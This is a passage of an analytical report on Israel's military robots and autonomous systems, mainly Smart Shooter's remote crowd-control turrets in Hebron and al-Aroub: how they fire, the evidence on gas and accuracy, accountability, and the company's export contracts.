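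Palestinians told reporters that the army loaded some of the carriers with explosives and blew them up beside buildings. *With booby-trapped robots loaded with explosives, Israel escalates killing and destruction*, by the advocacy group Euro-Med Human Rights Monitor, accuses the army of using such vehicles for killing and mass destruction in northern Gaza. These accusations are grave, but they concern where soldiers sent the vehicles and when they detonated them. Rules limited to autonomous weapons would not cover explosive vehicles that a person steers and detonates.

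Official language often blurs the difference between machines that choose targets and those that only steer themselves. In the Israel Ministry of Defense's *This is the First Robotics War* (2025), Yaron Sarig, who heads the ministry's AI and autonomy programme, claimed that Israel had deployed "tens of thousands of autonomous systems". He was counting drones as well as ground robots, and did not say how many could choose targets.

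On 9 September 2026 Elbit's FUSE business unveiled a set of systems that let one operator direct many drones and ground robots. The operator sets a task, and software called Dominion-X divides it among the machines and coordinates them. The range includes border defence systems that Elbit advertises as needing "minimal operator involvement". FUSE stressed that a person should make the final decision to strike, at least at this stage, according to the Israeli news site NEWSru.co.il (2026).

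Some of this equipment is already in use. Elbit Systems' *One2Many* (2026) reports that the company has delivered hundreds of unmanned ground vehicles worldwide and that customers in Israel, the United States and Europe use its systems. It also claims more than 100,000 hours of autonomous ground operation. If 200 vehicles shared those hours equally, each would have run for about 500 hours, or three weeks without a break. Elbit does not name an army that has had one operator control a large mixed group in combat, so that capability is best treated as only announced.

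Such a system would ease the problem of one operator with four guns, but the operator would have less attention to give each machine. If ten machines each proposed a target within the same minute, the operator would have six seconds for each decision. Bode and Watts's worry about nominal control would then apply to ground robots too, even though a person approved every shot.

The army is reorganising to use more of these machines. Eyal Zamir, its chief of staff, announced a new branch for AI and autonomous warfare that will oversee robots on land, in the air and at sea, according to Swan's *Robotics wars* (2026). Ben Kimon's *Israel unveils new IDF ‘Space Force’ to prepare for warfare beyond Earth* (2026) reports that the army was also setting up a robotics brigade in October. The army was still establishing the new branch in early December, Sky News Arabia reported.

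On 2 December Amir Baram, the defence ministry's director-general, predicted that "all wars may be led by robots in 10 years", as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Baram predicts robots will lead all wars, Israel eyes space, autonomous weapons*. His ministry funds and promotes such weapons. It is unclear whether by "led" he meant that robots would go in first under remote control, as the bulldozers already do in Gaza, or that they would choose their own targets.

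## The Smart Shooter turrets in Hebron and al-Aroub

Smart Shooter's turrets in the West Bank overlook streets and homes and fire crowd-control rounds, unlike the guns on the Gaza fence, which fire live ammunition at people approaching the border. The turrets have a human in the loop, because a soldier chooses each target and decides to fire, but a computer tracks the target and times the shot.

### The two installations

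In late September 2022, the Israeli newspaper Haaretz reported that the army had mounted the first turret over a roadblock on Shuhada Street in Hebron, where protesters and soldiers had often clashed. The army called the installation a pilot and said it would use only sponge-tipped bullets at that stage, not gas or stun grenades. It also ruled out "remote control of live gunfire". AURDIP, a French academic group, reposted the Haaretz article as *Israeli Army Installs Remote-control Crowd Dispersal System at Hebron Flashpoint*.

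Shuhada Street was once a centre of Palestinian life in the city. Israel closed it after a settler, Baruch Goldstein, killed 29 worshippers at the Ibrahimi Mosque in 1994, and now lets only residents through. Issa Amro, a Palestinian activist who lives in Hebron, said in ZNetwork's *Israel Using Palestinians as Lab Rats With AI Powered Gun at Checkpoint* that about 300 families use the checkpoint every day. He thought its fences and gates already protected it well enough.

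The army also mounted two turrets on a guard tower over the al-Aroub refugee camp, between Hebron and Bethlehem. An Associated Press photographer took pictures of them on 6 October. Haaretz had written in September that the system stood only in Hebron, so the army probably installed the al-Aroub turrets within the following two weeks. In the agency's full report, which the Los Angeles Times ran in November as *Israel deploys remote-controlled robotic guns in West Bank* (2022), witnesses said the turrets fired tear gas and sponge-tipped bullets when young Palestinians threw stones and firebombs at soldiers.

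The army's account doesn't fit these reports well. In a statement of 7 October 2022, *New Remote-Controlled System for Non-Lethal Means*, the IDF said it was still examining where to deploy the system and that the Hebron turret was "not being used operationally at this stage". The statement does not mention al-Aroub, where the turrets had been in place since at least 6 October. The published eyewitness accounts of firing come from al-Aroub, while the best-known criticism concerns Hebron.

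### How the turret fires

The operator watches the camera feed from inside a guard tower. To attack, the operator marks a person on the screen and chooses a munition. Software then tracks that person in the camera images. Once the operator presses the fire button, the computer releases the round only when it predicts a hit, based on distance, wind and the target's movement.

The company's rifle sights work in much the same way, except that the soldier has to line up the rifle with a firing window on the display, according to The Jerusalem Post (2026). On a turret, motors presumably aim the gun.

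The machine has therefore taken over two of the five steps in an attack, tracking the target and timing the shot. The operator selects the target and decides to fire. It is less clear whether the operator or the software detects the target. Smart Shooter sells another weapon station that finds possible targets automatically, but the army's statement mentions no such function in the West Bank turrets. If the software did highlight people in a crowd, the operator might gradually shift from choosing targets to approving its suggestions, the problem Bode and Watts describe in loitering munitions.

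Letting a computer time the shot creates a risk even when a person decides to shoot. The operator commits to firing shortly before the gun fires, and the army's statement doesn't specify a maximum delay. In that time the target may drop a stone or turn to leave. The software tracks the person's position, which isn't enough to determine whether there is still a reason to shoot.

### What to call it

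The turret's software tracks targets, but it doesn't choose them or decide to fire, and nobody has reported the turret firing machine-gun ammunition. Several accounts nevertheless call it an AI-controlled machine gun. The OECD's *Israel Deploys AI-Controlled Machine Gun at Hebron Checkpoint* (2022), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, describes a system that "autonomously tracks and fires at targets". The EurAsian Times quoted a post by Marwa Fatafta, a digital-rights advocate, that called it an "AI-powered automatic weapon".

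One resident's account may have added to the confusion. *Israel deploys AI-powered robot guns that can track targets* (Min, 2022) quotes Kamal Abu Hishesh, a 19-year-old student at al-Aroub, as saying that the gun "fires by itself". In the same sentence, he described a soldier seeing a boy and pressing "a button or something" first. His full account fairly describes how remote control with computer-timed fire would look from the street.

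Gizmodo had made a similar mistake about an earlier remote-controlled device near Bethlehem, which it first described as a machine gun before correcting its article to say that it was a riot-control tool. According to +972 Magazine's *Israeli army installs new, remote-controlled weapon atop separation wall*, the army said the device could fire tear gas and "skunk", a foul-smelling liquid, but later told the Israeli rights group B'Tselem that it fired only water.

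There is also no good evidence that the turret is a Smash Hopper, Smart Shooter's best-known remote weapon station, though the two may share software. The company unveiled the Hopper in July 2020 as a 15 kg mount for assault rifles that fire live rounds. It has safety features to ensure that only its operator can fire it, according to Lappin's *Smart Shooter announces lightweight remote weapon station*. In 2022, the company's website listed two rifle turrets but not the Hebron turret, according to VICE's *Israel Deploys AI-Powered Turret in the West Bank*. The army calls its device only a "Remote Controlled Non-Lethal Means Delivery System".

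### Gas, warnings and accuracy

People at al-Aroub said the turrets fired without warning and repeatedly covered the hillside camp in tear gas. "We don't open the window, we don't open the door," shopkeeper Hussein al-Muzyeen told the Associated Press. Abu Hishesh said the gun was faster than the soldiers and its gas could reach the far end of the camp.

Michal Mor, Smart Shooter's chief executive, answered critics by stressing the turret's accuracy. She said soldiers can follow specific people in a crowd and lock the turret onto specific parts of the body. The army added that operators can aim at "less sensitive" areas to reduce the risk of severe injury.

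This is a reasonable answer to worries about stray sponge-tipped bullets, but it barely addresses the complaint about gas. Even if a canister lands exactly where the operator wants it, the gas will still drift into nearby houses. The army doesn't address the claim about warnings in its statement either. It says that operators follow standing procedures, but not whether those procedures require a warning.

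The residents' evidence is testimony from a few people, with no count of canisters and no comparison with the months before the turrets arrived. Soldiers were already using a great deal of gas in the area. *Palestine*, a case study by the civil liberties network INCLO and the medical organisation Physicians for Human Rights, describes repeated heavy exposure in refugee camps outside Bethlehem. The turrets may have increased the amount of gas at al-Aroub or only changed where it came from. Several residents independently describe living with the gas, and the army has not published firing records that contradict them.

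The evidence for greater accuracy is also thin. A computer that corrects for distance and wind should beat a frightened soldier aiming by eye, but neither Mor nor the army gave hit rates for the turret. Mor went further and claimed that "none of the bystanders can be hit", which nobody could guarantee. According to Defence Blog's *Israel buys more Smart Shooter’s AI-guided weapon station* (2026), the Hopper's computer fires when the estimated chance of a hit passes a threshold that the operator sets. With a threshold of 90 per cent, one shot in ten could miss even if every estimate were correct.

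People also move after the gun has fired. A sponge-tipped bullet travelling at 80 metres per second, for example, would take half a second to cover 40 metres. Someone who ducked in that time could be hit in the face by a shot aimed at the leg. Small errors matter because Palestinians have lost eyes to such bullets and have sometimes been killed by them.

Mor and the army also said that the turrets save lives by keeping soldiers away from violence. A soldier behind a wall has less reason to panic and shoot. But Abu Hishesh described soldiers storming the camp almost nightly while the turret fired up and down the hill. If that is accurate, the turret was supporting soldiers on the ground, who still faced the stones and firebombs. It might also have made firing more frequent, since the operator risks nothing by firing. We would need injury figures for both sides from before and after the installation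 to decide between these effects, and the army has not released them.

### Malfunction, hacking and human judgment

Amro told Haaretz he worried that the Hebron turret might fail, which could affect many people because it stood "in the center of a heavily populated area". He later told the Associated Press that residents also feared that it would be misused or hacked and that nobody would be held accountable.

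The army replied that only trained and authorised soldiers operate the system, and that operational, technical, health and legal bodies had reviewed it before clearing it for certain uses. No public report describes a malfunction or a hack, so Amro's fears remain hypothetical, but they are reasonable for a networked weapon above a checkpoint. The review does little to settle them, because the army uses the weapon itself and has not published the review.

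Omar Shakir, then the Israel and Palestine director at Human Rights Watch, said Israel was on a "slide toward the digital dehumanization of weapons systems". He argued that the technology removes some of the human judgment that international law requires in policing. Mor replied that Smart Shooter's customers "always have a man in the loop making the decision regarding the legitimate target".

The campaigners' idea of digital dehumanisation applies much better to a weapon that selects people by sensor profile than to these turrets, whose operator sees a person on a screen and decides whether to shoot. Human Rights Watch called them "remote-controlled gun turrets" in 2023, though in a passage about Israel's development of autonomous weapons.

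A better argument doesn't depend on autonomy. *Lethal in Disguise 2* (2022), a study of crowd-control weapons by INCLO and Physicians for Human Rights, warns that remote operation deprives officers of details they need to use force judiciously. Protesters may also have no officer to talk to, which makes it harder to calm a confrontation. The study applies this argument mainly to drones and discusses the Hebron turret alongside them. The argument is weaker at al-Aroub, where the operators sit in a tower beside the camp. But a camera feed still cuts out most of the sound and much of the surroundings, and a person in the street cannot see who is aiming or speak to them.

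The army, by contrast, says the system improves commanders' supervision of their soldiers. It could be right, since a camera feed can be recorded and checked, unlike a soldier's view over a rifle. That would help an injured Palestinian only if investigators obtained the recording and acted on it.

### From sponge-tipped bullets to live ammunition

Paul Scharre, a former US Army sniper who worked at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told the Associated Press that automated systems could reduce violence because they aim better and have no emotions. But he also thought that without international rules, armies would eventually arm such systems to kill.

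The first point applies only partly to these turrets, because the computer has no emotions but the soldier who decides to fire does. Better aim reduces accidental injuries much more than intended ones, since an angry soldier can use an accurate gun to hurt someone deliberately.

Scharre's warning is easier to support, at least for remote control. Israel already had live-fire guns on the Gaza fence, and Smart Shooter was already selling the Hopper. An army policy kept live rounds out of the West Bank turrets, and the army can change a policy more easily than it can develop a weapon.

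According to one report, the army planned to go further. *Israel to Deploy Dozens of Autonomous Weapons Systems in West Bank* (2024), from the Libertarian Institute, an American advocacy group, cites Israel's Army Radio as saying that the army was preparing to place dozens of Samson weapon stations at checkpoints, settlement entrances and other points. The Samson is a different product that can carry machine guns. Armies ordinarily use it as a remote-controlled gun, so the institute's claim that it could fire lethal rounds "without human intervention" needs better support than a secondhand report. The report doesn't establish that the army carried out the plan, but it suggests that the 2022 limit on live fire applied to one device and not to the West Bank as a whole.

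### After the pilot

The army has not published results from the pilot or announced that it has ended the trial or removed the turrets. There is no public count of the rounds the turrets fired or the people they hit. No public record links a particular injury or death to them, but this is weak evidence of safety, because a doctor treating a wound from a sponge-tipped bullet may be unable to tell which gun fired it.

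The available evidence suggests that deployment has expanded modestly. Human Rights Watch's *Palestinian Forum Highlights Threats of Autonomous Weapons*, published after a Palestinian digital-rights forum in May 2023, mentioned turrets in Hebron and Bethlehem. Who Profits, a research centre that tracks companies involved in the occupation, places the Bethlehem turret on a military watchtower over the Aida refugee camp. Neither account includes firing data or an army statement about the Bethlehem site.

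The army's purchases of the Hopper are better documented, but they don't show that the crowd-control pilot succeeded. In May and June 2026 the defence ministry ordered more Hoppers, largely to counter the drones that Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group, was flying at troops and towns in the north. The June order would let the army mount them on dozens more platforms, according to All Israel News' *IDF expands deployment of AI-powered SMASH Hopper defense systems*. Smart Shooter also markets the Hopper for use against ground targets in towns.

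### Are the weapons tested on Palestinians and then exported?

Amro accuses the army of testing new technology on Palestinians so that companies can sell it abroad. "We are not a training and simulation for Israeli companies," he told the Associated Press. Mona Shtaya of 7amleh, a Palestinian digital-rights group, made the same accusation about surveillance technology at the 2023 forum.

The army concedes part of this, since it described the turrets as a pilot and said it was testing them. It did so in places where Palestinians live and could not opt out. Such weapons have also spread before. INCLO and Physicians for Human Rights' *The Gaza Strip and Israel* traces how security forces used sponge-tipped bullets, skunk water and gas-dropping drones on Palestinians in the occupied territories before the police adopted them inside Israel. This is evidence that weapons pass from the army to the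 Israeli police, but not that they are exported.

The company's 2026 contracts are the most useful evidence about its exports. The prices below come from Defence Blog and two Jerusalem Post articles, *Smart Shooter secures $150m. contract for SMASH 2000LE counter-drone systems* and *Israeli company Smart Shooter wins $1.1 million NATO counter-drone contract*. SMASH is the company's name for its family of fire control systems.

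| Month | Buyer | Product | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | US counter-drone task force | SMASH systems | $2.4m, up to $4.7m with options |
| May | US Army | SMASH 3000SA rifle sights | $10.7m |
| May | Israeli defence ministry | Hopper weapon stations | Up to 14.6m shekels (about $5m) |
| June | US Marine Corps | Portable fire control systems | $3.4m, up to $5.8m with options |
| June | US Navy | SMASH systems | $1.8m |
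| June | Israeli defence ministry | Hopper weapon stations | Up to 7.4m shekels ($2.5m) |
| September | US counter-drone task force | SMASH 2000LE rifle sights | Up to $150m |
| November | A European NATO country | Counter-drone fire control systems | $1.1m |

None of these contracts is known to include the West Bank turret, and the only buyer listed for remote weapon stations is Israel. The $150 million deal is for sights that help soldiers shoot down small drones with their own rifles. *Smart Shooter secures counter-UAS contract from JIATF-401* (Swagath, 2026) reports that this sum is a ceiling on orders over three years. The earlier American contracts in the table add up to $18.3 million before options, so the company would need far larger orders to reach the ceiling.

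Smart Shooter also had foreign customers before anyone reported the Hebron turret, so the turrets cannot have won it those customers. By autumn 2022 it had contracts with the US Department of Defense, the Dutch and German armies and the Indian navy, according to the interview with Amro that ZNetwork published.

The charge is stronger against the rifle sights. Who Profits reports that Israeli soldiers began using them in 2018, during the mass protests at the Gaza fence, and that infantry used them widely in Gaza after October 2023. In November 2023 Smart Shooter posted a photograph on Facebook of soldiers in Gaza and announced that its SMASH 3000 was "now in action". The US Army bought sights from the same series in 2026. Smart Shooter calls the whole SMASH family "combat-proven" in a company announcement published by EDR Magazine, *Smart Shooter to Supply SMASH Hopper lightweight remote-controlled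 weapon stations* (2026).

The company uses its weapons' record with the Israeli army, including in Gaza, to sell them abroad. It is much harder to show that the army deployed them to create that record, or that foreign buyers were paying for it. The American task force wanted protection from drones, and a sight's performance against people in Gaza is little evidence of whether it can hit a drone. The evidence supports the claim that Israel tested the crowd-control turret on Palestinians but, so far, not that it exported the weapon.
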